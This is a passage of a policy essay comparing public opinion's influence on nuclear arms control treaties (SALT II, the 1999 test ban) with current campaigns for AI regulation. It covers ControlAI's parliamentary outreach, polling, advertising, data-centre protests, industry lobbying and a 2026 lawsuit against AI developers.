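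Taken alone, the views of middle-income people predicted policy fairly well. But when Gilens and Page put them in one model with the views of the affluent and the positions of interest groups, their effect fell almost to zero. With the other two influences held neutral, a proposed change had about a 30 percent chance of being adopted whether few or many middle-income people wanted it. For the affluent, the chance rose from 18 percent when one in five supported the change to 45 percent when four in five did, and interest groups made a similar difference.

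Critics replied that the two income groups rarely want different things. Their preferences had a correlation of 0.78 (1 would be perfect agreement), which leaves few cases that could show whose opinion counted. Bashir (2015) argued that the method is therefore likely to underestimate the influence of middle-income people. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about nine in ten of the same questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way only 53 percent of the time. The original study's model also explained only about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes. The study is therefore weak evidence that ordinary people's opinions have no influence.

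In Gilens and Page's data, policy changes that a narrow majority of the public wanted happened about 30 percent of the time, and those that 80 percent wanted happened only 43 percent of the time. This finding doesn't depend on separating the preferences of the rich from those of the middle class. Gilens and Page attribute the low rates to a political system designed to make change difficult. A treaty needs more votes in the Senate than an ordinary bill, so its chances are presumably worse.

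Politicians do take public opinion into account when they are told what it is. Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2020), in *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, gave members of the Israeli parliament a hypothetical crisis and varied what they read about public opinion. Members were more willing to use force when they had read that the public supported it, and they expected defying the public to hurt them politically. Chu and Recchia (2022) found in an experiment that information about public opinion also changed the foreign policy preferences of British members of Parliament.

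These experiments show that public opinion can influence legislators directly, which Gilens and Page's data can't rule out. But a legislator answering a survey faces no pressure from party leaders, donors or lobbyists. The researchers also gave legislators one clear poll result. In real debates, each side brings its own polls, and officials often misjudge public opinion, as Kertzer and colleagues found.

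### Graham's bands of public support

Graham tried to work out how much support is enough. He sorted opinion into five bands and compared them with what happened in his four cases.

| Public support | Graham's name for it | What he thought it could achieve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 50% | Plurality | It rarely influences decisions. |
| 50–59% | Majority | A popular president can defy it, but gives opponents an opening. |
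| 60–69% | Consensus | It influences policy even against powerful government agencies. |
| 70–79% | Preponderance | It gets its way and deters opponents from fighting. |
| 80% or more | Virtual unanimity | It sweeps all opposition aside. |

*Source: Graham.*

One definition of public "consensus" sets the threshold at roughly two-thirds because a treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate. But support from two-thirds of the public does not guarantee support from the same share of the Senate, because each state has two senators regardless of its population. The 17 least populous states, which held about 7 percent of the population in the 2020 census, have 34 senators, enough to block a treaty.

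Graham also argued that when support is between 60 and 69 percent, political leaders still have to find out what people think and describe the treaty in terms they already accept. The advice is sensible, but it makes his scheme hard to refute, because anyone can blame a popular treaty's failure on poor communication. It is also unclear which poll question should determine which band a treaty falls into, a problem that was central to the dispute over SALT II.

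### SALT II and the rival polls

American and Soviet negotiators began work on SALT II in November 1972, and Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed it in June 1979. The treaty limited each country to 2,250 long-range missiles and bombers until 1985. Few Americans followed the details. In January 1979, 23 percent could name the two countries involved, and by November 38 percent could.

Carter's pollster, Pat Caddell, had found strong support for arms control and expected it to extend to the SALT II treaty. Public opinion analysts at the State Department thought people could want an arms control agreement without wanting this one. NBC News and the Associated Press asked about both in the same surveys. About 70 percent of respondents consistently favoured an agreement to limit nuclear weapons. The results were very different for SALT II, where interviewers first asked whether people had heard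 or read enough to have an opinion.

| 1979 | Favour SALT II (%) | Oppose (%) | Not sure (%) | Not heard enough (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | 13 | 6 | 2 | 79 |
| April | 26 | 7 | 3 | 64 |
| July | 21 | 17 | 4 | 58 |
| September | 20 | 23 | 3 | 54 |
| October | 25 | 26 | 5 | 44 |

*Source: Graham.*

These surveys support the State Department's view less decisively than Graham thinks, because only the SALT II question invited people to say that they didn't know enough. Platt (1982), in *The Politics of Arms Control and the Strategic Balance*, reports 72 percent in favour of the treaty in April, but that counts only the 36 percent of the sample who felt able to answer. Among people with an opinion, then, support for the treaty in April was about as high as the whole public's support for arms control in general, but by September it had fallen to 43 percent.

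The share of all Americans who favoured SALT II was almost the same in October (25 percent) as in April (26 percent), although Platt describes a precipitous decline in support. The share who opposed it rose from 7 to 26 percent. Some people may have switched sides in both directions, but the simplest reading is that about a fifth of the public formed an opinion during those six months and nearly all of them opposed the treaty. Graham's other evidence supports his general point, since support never rose much above 40 percent even in polls without NBC's filter.

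The Committee on the Present Danger, a group of prominent supporters of a stronger defence, did the most to organise the opposition. One of its leaders, Paul Nitze, had helped negotiate the previous SALT agreement. In March 1979 the committee commissioned its own poll, which offered people five positions on the treaty. Eight percent strongly supported it, and 12 percent found it disappointing but would support it on balance. Forty-two percent said they wanted "more protection for the United States" first, 9 percent strongly opposed it, and 30 percent did not know enough.

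The committee could therefore report that only a fifth of Americans supported the treaty. But the most popular answer was easy to choose, because almost anyone would like more protection and the question left out the risk that asking for it might mean losing the agreement. Other questions in the poll included specific objections to the treaty, such as its failure to count the Soviet Backfire bomber, which could reach the United States.

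Supporters could also cite questions worded in their favor. In a Harris survey that January, 85 percent agreed that it was vital for the two countries to reach an agreement at a time when they could "blow each other up with nuclear weapons". But 58 percent also agreed that an agreement would be worthless, even with inspections, because the Russians would find a way to cheat. Advocates on either side could quote the survey, though at least 43 percent of the sample must have agreed with both statements.

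The argument over polls became public. The Hoover Institution's *Committee on the Present Danger records, 1976-1992* include a letter that Nitze and a colleague published in the *Washington Post* in March 1979 under the heading "Polls Apart". *Public Opinion Poll on SALT II*, an article on the website of the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly, attacked Harris for reporting that Americans approved of ending all nuclear tests by 74 to 17 percent. It said Harris should have asked about an agreement that stopped American tests and let the Soviets continue. Nobody had proposed such a treaty, although the article's underlying worry about Soviet cheating was common.

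The committee talked mostly about Soviet military strength and low American defence spending, on which the public already tended to agree with it, rather than about the treaty's clauses. In 1978 more Americans wanted their country to equal the Soviet Union in military strength than to surpass it, but by October 1979, 49 percent wanted superiority and 43 percent equality. Graham finds that opinion on defence had begun to grow more hawkish before the committee existed. He credits the committee mainly with connecting the treaty to an existing public worry, and with moving opinion on SALT II by 10 points at most.

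The administration's campaign was much worse. The administration sent hundreds of officials around the country to explain the treaty to local opinion leaders, in language few other people would have understood. About 6 percent of the public could name an advantage of the treaty related to its purpose. One easily understood selling point was that the Soviet Union would have to destroy several hundred missiles and the United States none. Speechwriters left this point for the last paragraphs of speeches because experts thought the missiles were militarily unimportant.

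Platt adds that officials too often presented SALT II as a modest step towards a better agreement. This conceded a point to its critics and disappointed senators who wanted deeper cuts, such as George McGovern and Mark Hatfield. Graham cites research in which only presidents with approval ratings above 50 percent could shift opinion, and Carter's was below that. Graham worked at the government's arms control agency at the time, so he knew the campaign well, but he was also describing the failure of colleagues who had ignored advice like his.

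After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter asked the Senate to put off the treaty, and it never came to a vote. The invasion certainly removed whatever chance of approval was left. Platt believes a more skilful administration could have got SALT II approved almost unchanged, whereas Graham thinks the effort was doomed before the final stage. The October poll supports Graham's view, because by then as many people opposed the treaty as supported it. But 44 percent of the public still had no opinion, and senators might have voted for a treaty that most voters were not following.

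SALT II fits Graham's lowest band if one counts support for the treaty, but it contradicts his second-highest band if one counts support for arms control. Graham can explain this by saying that the two poll questions measure different things. But anyone using his bands to predict whether an AI treaty will succeed would need to know in advance which question will matter.

### The 1999 vote on the test ban

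President Bill Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. It would have banned the underground tests that the 1963 treaty still allowed, and large majorities of Americans supported it in polls. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, blocked hearings on it for two years. The Senate then took it up at short notice and rejected it on 13 October 1999, with 48 senators in favour, 51 against and one answering "present".

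The Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty. With all 100 present, supporters needed 67 votes and fell 19 short. Even if all 45 Democrats had voted for the treaty, it would have needed 22 more votes, and only four Republicans supported it. Opponents needed 34 votes to block it and had 51.

The treaty failed to win even a simple majority. The two-thirds rule explains why supporters could hardly have won without substantial Republican help, but not why 51 senators felt safe voting against something so popular. On Graham's account, public support at this level should have deterred them.

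High public support has not always kept arms control treaties in force. In CISSM's *Americans on Nuclear Weapons* (2019), a University of Maryland survey, more than eight in ten people favoured keeping arms control treaties with Russia. That same year, the United States withdrew from the 1987 INF Treaty. Another CISSM study, published by the Arms Control Association, found that almost all Americans and Russians gave cooperation high priority while the arms control process was deteriorating. Neither result shows that people objected to a particular decision. Someone could support treaties with Russia in general and still want to leave the INF Treaty, which the United States said Russia had broken.

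The INF withdrawal also shows that leaving a treaty is easier than joining one. A treaty needs the approval of 67 senators if all are present, but in practice a president can withdraw from one without asking the Senate.

Presidents can also observe limits that the Senate has not approved. The Reagan administration at first kept to the terms of SALT II, and after 1999 the United States continued its halt to nuclear tests without ratifying the test ban treaty. Voice of the People, an organisation that briefs citizens before surveying them, found that 87 percent approved of continuing this halt. This kind of restraint does not need Senate approval, which may make it attractive for AI. But the other country knows that the next president can end it.

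### Low salience and intense minorities

A senator has little to fear from a majority whose votes don't depend on the issue, so a small group of committed opponents can outweigh it. Suppose that 80 of every 100 voters in a state favour a treaty and 20 oppose it, but only two of the supporters would choose a candidate because of it, compared with five of the opponents. The senator would then gain more votes by opposing the treaty.

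The public has usually given arms control low priority. In a December 2010 Gallup poll, 40 percent of Americans said it was very important for Congress to complete action by the end of the year on New START, a treaty with Russia on long-range weapons. That was well below the figures for taxes and unemployment benefits. The Senate still approved the treaty that month, 71 to 26, because enough Republicans were willing to vote yes. A treaty can therefore pass when the public gives it low priority, but the decision is left to senators and the people who lobby them.

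An intense minority can also help arms control. In 1969 Richard Nixon wanted to build a system to shoot down incoming missiles, and more of the public supported the idea than opposed it. But letters to the *New York Times* ran two to one against it, and scientists, columnists and local protesters opposed it too. Graham estimates that these opponents made up less than a tenth of the public. They still persuaded a dozen more senators to oppose it and nearly got the Senate to refuse the money. Many politicians mistook their views for those of the public because they were the people who wrote letters and marched.

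Three years later the Senate voted 88 to 2 to approve a treaty limiting such systems. Nixon, a conservative, had negotiated it, and his strongest supporters gradually came to support it. Graham cautions that only about a tenth of the public needed the reassurance of Nixon's reputation, and that the treaty would have been popular without them. Even if that is true of the public, the conservative senators most likely to fight a treaty had less reason to fight one that Nixon had negotiated.

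### Doubts about verification

Opponents of a popular treaty can usually say that they favour its purpose, such as a ban on tests or equal limits on missiles, but that this agreement would not catch cheats. Acton (2010) points out that an opposition party can always think of stronger verification than the countries have agreed on, and that the 1999 debate was a stark example. The objection is hard to answer because no inspection system is perfect, and a government that demands a better one may get no treaty at all.

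The public was receptive to this argument. Most of Harris's respondents in 1979 expected the Russians to cheat even under inspection, and many of those people wanted an agreement anyway. Opponents only had to make this suspicion outweigh the hope for an agreement, which didn't require changing anyone's values. Acton also quotes the historian Lawrence Freedman's warning that an aroused public is as likely to slow disarmament as to speed it up. As more people formed a view on SALT II in 1979, opposition rose.

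Some doubts about the nuclear test ban were sincere and technically serious. Small underground explosions were still hard to identify, and a country that cheated might learn something useful from one. Voters who favoured a ban also wanted one that worked, so a senator who voted against the treaty in 1999 was not necessarily ignoring the public. But if opponents can always raise doubts of this kind, support for a treaty in principle poorly predicts support for it after a campaign.

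### How far the nuclear record carries over to AI

People who work on AI governance often compare AI with nuclear weapons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons. She argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because people can borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn which methods failed, and remember that governments once seriously discussed giving an international body control of a technology.

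Hatz's conclusion is reasonable, but her sample favours it. She included only works that engaged with a nuclear case or theory and made recommendations for AI, which would have excluded work by many people who think the comparison is useless. She sorted the works into early development, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules, with no category for public opinion. The review is therefore better evidence about which institutions might be borrowed for AI than about whether voters and senators would behave as they did in 1979 or 1999.

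People can see more of AI for themselves than they could of the atomic bomb. Secrecy let General Groves mislead a president about the bomb, but more than a billion people now use AI and can judge without a politician's help whether a chatbot gives good advice or does part of their job. This should make opinions about everyday AI harder for leaders to shift. Using AI helps people much less in judging the dangers that an international treaty would address, because AI companies test their most capable models in private before anyone else can use them.

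Wide use of AI also gives people something to lose from limits on it. A limit on AI might delay a product that people want or depend on at work, whereas a limit on warheads took away nothing they used. So far this has not made users friendly to the industry. Most daily users in the University of Southern California survey also thought the government was doing too little, although the survey did not measure whether they would give anything up.

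Governments owned the nuclear weapons they negotiated over, whereas the American government has less control over the private companies that build AI, as McNamara (2024) notes in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*. When Eisenhower agreed to pause nuclear tests in 1958, he only had to stop his own government from testing. A president who promised to halt large training runs would need legal power over companies. Some of that power already exists, as the use of export controls against Anthropic showed, but a lasting limit would probably need a law as well as a treaty. Opponents could then challenge the limit in the House of Representatives and the courts as well as the Senate.

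Private ownership of AI brings more organised interests into the debate, and in Gilens and Page's data such groups had a clear influence on policy. Nuclear policy also attracted some private lobbying, for instance when uranium-mine owners lobbied Bernard Baruch. AI companies are far richer than those owners were, though they don't all want the same thing. According to McNamara, AI experts also have closer commercial ties than the scientists who worked on government nuclear programmes. People may therefore suspect that an AI researcher's public warning is good for business, a suspicion Oppenheimer did not face.

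Several works in Hatz's review give the lack of an AI disaster with the effect of Hiroshima as a reason to expect less agreement about the danger. But Röhrlich, a historian of the International Atomic Energy Agency, argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that it is too simple to say the shock of 1945 convinced leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Several of the people involved doubted that anyone could stop it, and the agency did not open until 1957. An AI catastrophe might make the issue far more salient, but judging by this record, it would not by itself produce an agreement, or produce one quickly.

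Opponents of an AI treaty may find verification even easier to attack than it was in 1999. Inspectors can count missiles, and seismometers can detect underground explosions, but a company can copy software without leaving a comparable trace. Some researchers whose work Hatz reviewed think the problem is manageable if inspectors focus on the advanced chips needed for large training runs, since these are physical objects made by a few suppliers. Others point out that chips are harder to detect than uranium, and that a trained model, once released, can spread without them. Engineers may eventually determine how much cheating would go undetected under an AI treaty, but senators would still have to decide how much they could accept, and opponents would have an incentive to call any amount unacceptable.

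Radioactive fallout from nuclear tests reached nearly everyone, but the superpowers could prevent most of it in 1963 without ending the arms race. Political complaints about AI mainly concern lost jobs and new data centres, which are more personal and local than fallout was and may influence more votes. But a government can respond to these complaints without an international agreement or limits on training more powerful models. It can pay for retraining, make data centres cover their own electricity costs, or keep them away from towns. A campaign that wins support on jobs and electricity bills could find, as the opponents of nuclear testing did, that politicians have dealt with the complaint and left the larger danger in place.

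## How advocacy groups and companies try to shape the AI debate

Campaigners who want limits on AI mostly try to convince lawmakers that the danger is real and that voters would support them for acting on it. Companies that oppose new rules often get what they want if lawmakers do nothing, and in Britain, at least, they meet ministers far more often than campaigners do. The best-documented campaign is run by ControlAI, a non-profit that has persuaded more than a hundred British politicians to sign a warning about superintelligence. Even for this campaign, there is much better evidence of how many people signed than of whether governments changed their policies.

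### Open letters and statements

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading laboratory paused, and Musk started his own AI company that year.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war. It called for no specific action, which probably made it easier for the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to sign. Campaigners have quoted it ever since. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* (2024) uses it to argue for an international AI organisation inspired by the Baruch Plan. The essay presents that plan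 as a lost chance for nuclear disarmament, but doesn't mention that a survey of Soviet resources was to come first.

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute launched a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence (Nolan, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'*, 2025). Besides Prince Harry and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, the signatories included Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and several evangelical leaders (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026). More than 120,000 people had signed after just over a month (Future of Life Institute, *FLI Newsletter November 2025*, 2025).

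The mix of signatories may matter more than their number. In Zaller's model, people resist a message when they can tell it comes from the other side, which is hard to tell when both Bannon and Rice have signed it. But the statement may have attracted such a broad group partly because signatories read it differently. It calls for a "prohibition", yet the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

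The Future of Life Institute released a poll alongside the statement. The communications firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults by text message and through a survey panel (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). Sixty-four percent said that superhuman AI should not be built until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be built. Five percent wanted development "as quickly as possible", according to the institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Max Tegmark, the institute's president, restated this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure includes roughly 31 percent of respondents who chose neither the fastest development nor a delay or ban.

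The statement makes "strong public buy-in" a condition for lifting the ban but doesn't specify how much support that would take. A government that adopted it would have to choose a threshold and a poll question, and recent polling suggests that the choice of question would determine whether the threshold was met.

The demand for a ban has since reached Congress. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligence and create a cabinet department for AI, according to Barrett (2026), *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. The bill also followed the July hacking and the company heads' call for a slowdown, so it is weak evidence that the statement worked.

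A newer petition, Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, is better designed to influence lawmakers. Online video creators with more than 300 million subscribers between them ask people to support "a global slowdown through international agreements". The form asks for a postal code so the organisers can send each signature to the signer's representative. Several hundred names from her own district might worry a member of Congress who can easily ignore 120,000 from around the world.

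### ControlAI in the British Parliament

ControlAI began contacting British politicians in December 2024 without knowing any of them. Its staff brief each politician privately about the risk of extinction from AI, ask them to sign a statement, and later ask for a speech or an amendment. Signatories say that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and ask the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems. By May 2026, about three staff members had obtained signatures from 125 politicians, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI’s parliamentary outreach?*.

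Meetings seem to have worked far better than mass emails. Of the politicians who met ControlAI and did not already support it, 48.5 percent went on to sign, or about one signature for every two meetings. British subscribers to its mailing list sent more than 10,000 emails, which produced an estimated five to ten signatures, or at most one per thousand emails. Some of the difference must come from who agreed to meet, since politicians willing to discuss superintelligence are presumably more receptive to begin with.

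The same analysis compares ControlAI's campaign with eight other British campaigns and calls it one of the fastest in recent political history. Members of a group that works with ControlAI wrote the analysis, and they disclose the connection. The conclusion also depends on counting peers and members of the devolved legislatures. Only about half of the 93 Westminster signatories are MPs, and the campaign compares less favourably when only MPs are counted.

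| Campaign | What it wanted | MPs signed | Time taken | MPs per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ControlAI | Binding rules for the most powerful AI | about 46 | 16 months | about 35 |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature law | 192 | 5.5 years | 35 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on the European Union | 87 | 12 months | 87 |
| The Big Ask | A climate change law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 |

*Source: lgonza; annual rates calculated from those figures.*

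On this measure, ControlAI was about as fast as Zero Hour and much slower than the Big Ask and the People's Pledge. That is still a good result for three people with an unfamiliar cause. Friends of the Earth, which ran the Big Ask, had well over a hundred staff and only asked MPs to sign a parliamentary motion. The People's Pledge had a wealthy chairman and got Boris Johnson's signature within ten days.

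A politician's signature on ControlAI's statement is weak evidence of what they would vote for, because the text mentions neither a ban nor a treaty. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads the campaign, says that success would include serious investment in Britain's own AI. Another signatory might want less AI altogether.

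In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, signed a letter asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban on superintelligence and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement. ControlAI published the letter, as Stan reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and ControlAI supporter, had introduced a bill containing the ban under a procedure that gives a backbencher a few minutes to make the case for a new law. Such bills rarely pass without the government's help, and the government said this one was the wrong approach.

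On 30 November Burnham warned a parliamentary committee that a "dangerous tipping point" in AI was near. He wanted governments to commit jointly to permanent human control of the technology, according to Self's *Burnham* (2026). His demand resembles ControlAI's position, but Xi Jinping has made much the same demand and is not proposing to stop building AI. After the events of that summer and autumn, Burnham could have reached this view without hearing from any campaigner.

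ControlAI hopes that enough countries will come to treat superintelligence as they treat nuclear war, and will then press the rest with inspections and sanctions. Reviewing its first year, ControlAI (2026) reported that it had briefed 279 lawmakers by March 2026 and was expanding in Canada, Germany and the United States. Its Canadian statement is more ambitious than the British one, asking Canada to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence, according to AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*. The strategy's weakness is that neither Britain nor Canada can stop an American or Chinese company from building superintelligence. ControlAI had about one full-time staff member working on the US Congress, and in nine months had briefed 18 of its 535 members, along with staff in more than 90 offices.

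### Stories against expert information

ControlAI's figures have no comparison group, so they can't show how politicians would have responded to a different message. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, worked with an AI think tank to email different messages to more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. They randomly assigned each office to receive a story about AI, expert information about it, or, as a control, background on the think tank. The emails also emphasised either technological competition or ethics. They then recorded which offices clicked on links and which signed up for and attended a webinar.

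Stories raised engagement by 34 percent over the control email, and expert information raised it by 28 percent. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. Emphasizing ethics worked as well as emphasizing economics. Offices in states with less experience of AI policy and offices in more professional legislatures engaged more with both stories and expert information. In a later article, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), Schiff and Schiff suggest that stories help legislators learn about an issue quickly.

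Because offices received their emails at random, the experiment is strong evidence about what gets attention. But it measured clicks rather than votes, and some of the clicks may have come from assistants. It also took place in late 2021, according to The Living Library, a year before ChatGPT appeared, when an email about AI was presumably more of a novelty. The result for states with little experience suggests that campaigners gain most by reaching politicians early, which favours ControlAI's approach of briefing those who have never heard of superintelligence.

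### Polls written for lawmakers

Politicians who believe warnings about AI may still keep quiet because they fear how voters will react, and advocacy groups commission polls partly to remove that fear. Chu and Recchia's experiment with British MPs provides some support for this tactic.

In *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), the consumer group Public Citizen collects about two dozen polls and warns that lawmakers who side with the industry are "on the wrong side of public opinion". One poll, from January 2024, is aimed at politicians' fear of losing elections. In it, 76 percent of voters, including 71 percent of Republicans, said they would prefer a candidate who supported regulating AI. As with Quinnipiac's similar question in 2026, the answers are weak evidence of how people would vote.

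The memo's opening overstates its evidence by saying that voters "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment". The polls it lists mostly show that people want rules or a slower pace, and in one of them only 17 percent would never allow AI at the level of a human expert. TechNet's summary of its poll on state laws exaggerated the results in the industry's favour. A lawmaker who read only the first page of either document would be misinformed.

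Groups also release polls together with statements, so that lawmakers see organised and public support on the same day. Supporters of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include teachers' and actors' unions, Christian leaders, the conservative-leaning Institute for Family Studies and several AI safety groups. The accompanying survey, described in the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), asked 1,004 likely voters to choose between opposing statements, and more than eight in ten supported human oversight of AI. This format avoids agreement bias, but a sponsor who writes both statements can still make one unattractive.

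Independent polls also find the worry these groups describe. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, 17 percent of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade and 42 percent expected a negative one. Commissioned polls are less reliable as evidence that this worry translates into support for a particular policy.

### Advertising on both sides

The Future of Life Institute also buys advertising. In February 2026 it launched Protect What's Human, a campaign on which it said it could spend up to $8 million, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina (Hardin, 2026, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*). North Carolina's share was $1.2 million for television, streaming and online advertisements (Cardinal & Pine, 2026, *NC ad campaign calls for AI regulations to protect what’s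 human*), or about 11 cents per resident.

The industry's equivalent is Build American AI, which promotes federal regulation in place of state laws. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that the group was preparing a multimillion-dollar campaign. It is an offshoot of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections).

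It is hard to tell whether any of this advertising changed opinion. Polls taken before and after the advertisements, in North Carolina and in a similar state without them, would give a rough answer, but neither side has an obvious reason to pay for a study that might show it had wasted its money. Jasmine Sun, a journalist who reports on the AI industry, doubts that advertising can repair the companies' reputation. The companies spent years talking up the risks to attract staff and investors, she pointed out in an interview with 80000_Hours (2026), *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*, so reassurance now looks like a change of story.

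The North Carolina advertisements are about relationships, values and work. This fits research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers working on AI safety. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the research found existential risk ranked lowest among the public's concerns about AI. Extinction was among the highest-rated reasons not to develop advanced AI in the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 poll, but its respondents had just read descriptions of expert-level and superhuman AI. People may fear superintelligence when they have to think about it, but mention their jobs when they think about AI in general. An advertiser with thirty seconds will usually choose jobs, and so will mostly build support for rules that one country can make alone.

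### Protest and data centres

PauseAI, founded in 2023, holds demonstrations for an international pause, and a smaller group called Stop AI has blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. Neither has drawn a crowd close to the size of the one that marched for the nuclear freeze in 1982. PauseAI has also tried quieter methods, such as the film showing described in its *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament*.

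Opposition to data centres is a much bigger movement. People in the Annenberg survey disliked the idea of having a data centre nearby, The Brighter Side of News reported in *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*. Sun describes a loose coalition that includes environmentalists, unions worried about jobs, and social conservatives alarmed by companion chatbots. Most of them see AI as the latest way for billionaires to gain power, rather than a uniquely dangerous technology. She thinks they protest at data centres because they feel they have no other way to influence the companies.

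This anger helps safety campaigners by giving politicians a reason to care. Sun says that between February and March 2026 policymakers in Washington went from dismissing AI to scrambling for a response, because their constituents were worried. She also found that they wanted more policy ideas than anyone could supply. A safety group with a finished proposal could therefore do well, even if constituents had complained about something else.

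A town that blocks a data centre may only push it to the next county or to another country, where developers can train the same models. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, opposition to new local data centres dropped when respondents were offered guardrails on AI instead, which suggests that many opponents would settle for domestic rules. Some safety campaigners worry that the protests will draw effort away from the largest risks. Sun shares that concern but thinks broad protest and precise policymaking can coexist.

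Anger about data centres probably makes national regulation more likely but does little for international control, since almost nobody at planning meetings is asking for an agreement with China. The anger also carries a risk, because opponents of the cause could use further violence to discredit peaceful campaigners. Someone has already thrown a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, and someone else fired shots at the home of a politician who had supported a data centre.

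### Company lobbying and the China argument

AI companies do much of their persuading in private. British government disclosures from late 2024 to the end of 2025 show at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its supporters, according to lgonza. The science and technology department alone held 314, about five a week. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings with that department, while all non-industry organisations together had 28. The advocacy group ControlAI had about one meeting with ministers across all departments.

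The people who counted these meetings support ControlAI, but anyone can check the disclosures. They acknowledge that the comparison is not like for like, because ControlAI mostly approached ordinary MPs and peers, and that ministers are supposed to meet the industries they deal with. Their count leaves out meetings with MPs and special advisers, which nobody has to disclose. The figures are good evidence of access but don't show what the companies asked for or whether they got it.

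Companies also pay for research. Technology companies help fund ITIF, the technology think tank that attacked Blue Rose's survey. Several of ITIF's criticisms were fair, so a funder's interest is a reason to check an argument rather than to dismiss it. Groups on both sides are called think tanks. Hardin, for example, applies the label to the Future of Life Institute, which lobbies, advertises and organises petitions.

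The industry's most important argument against regulation is that it would slow American companies while Chinese companies carried on, leaving the United States to face a rival with better AI. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) lists geopolitics, economics and ethics as three especially prominent ways of presenting AI to American policymakers. The argument about China works best against a long halt by one country. It is weaker against safety testing, which might delay a model by only weeks.

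Campaigners for a treaty accept part of this argument. Scher and colleagues reject a pause by the United States alone for much the same reason, and conclude that a pause must bind China too. The two sides disagree mainly about whether China would sign a treaty and whether anyone could catch it cheating. Companies that cite China only to oppose domestic rules do not address the case for a treaty.

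Public Citizen says Americans overwhelmingly reject the argument that AI development must move fast to keep China from getting ahead. It cites a 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 75 percent of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "a careful, controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible. But the poll described the careful approach as a way to keep dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, and did not mention that China might get ahead. A Politico poll in September 2026 that did mention falling behind found people divided.

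### The lawsuit of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, soon after the midterm elections, Public Citizen and three other non-profits asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or releasing new models. The groups claim that the companies have broken California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with people's use of property such as computer systems (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The complaint lists five practices as unlawful, including letting AI systems improve themselves and developing superintelligence (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*).

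California generally lets a private party sue under this law only if it has lost money or property. The groups therefore say that the threat from new models forced them to divert resources from other work. The companies could dispute that claim without arguing about whether AI is dangerous. When the suit became public, no court had ruled on it and no defendant had filed a response.

The complaint relies partly on what company leaders have said. Amodei has said there is a one in four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", and Musk has talked of "civilization destruction". Campaigners have long quoted such remarks to persuade the public. If the remarks also help plaintiffs in court, company lawyers will presumably advise executives to stop making them, and campaigners would lose a source of some of their best quotes.

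Winning the lawsuit would bring about a halt without a majority in Congress or a popular campaign. That looks unlikely, since a judge would have to use a state consumer law to shut down the main work of five of the world's largest AI developers. The order would also not restrain any Chinese company. The more realistic benefit is publicity, and perhaps internal documents if the case gets far enough for the court to order the companies to hand them over.

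### Who pays, and what each side says about it

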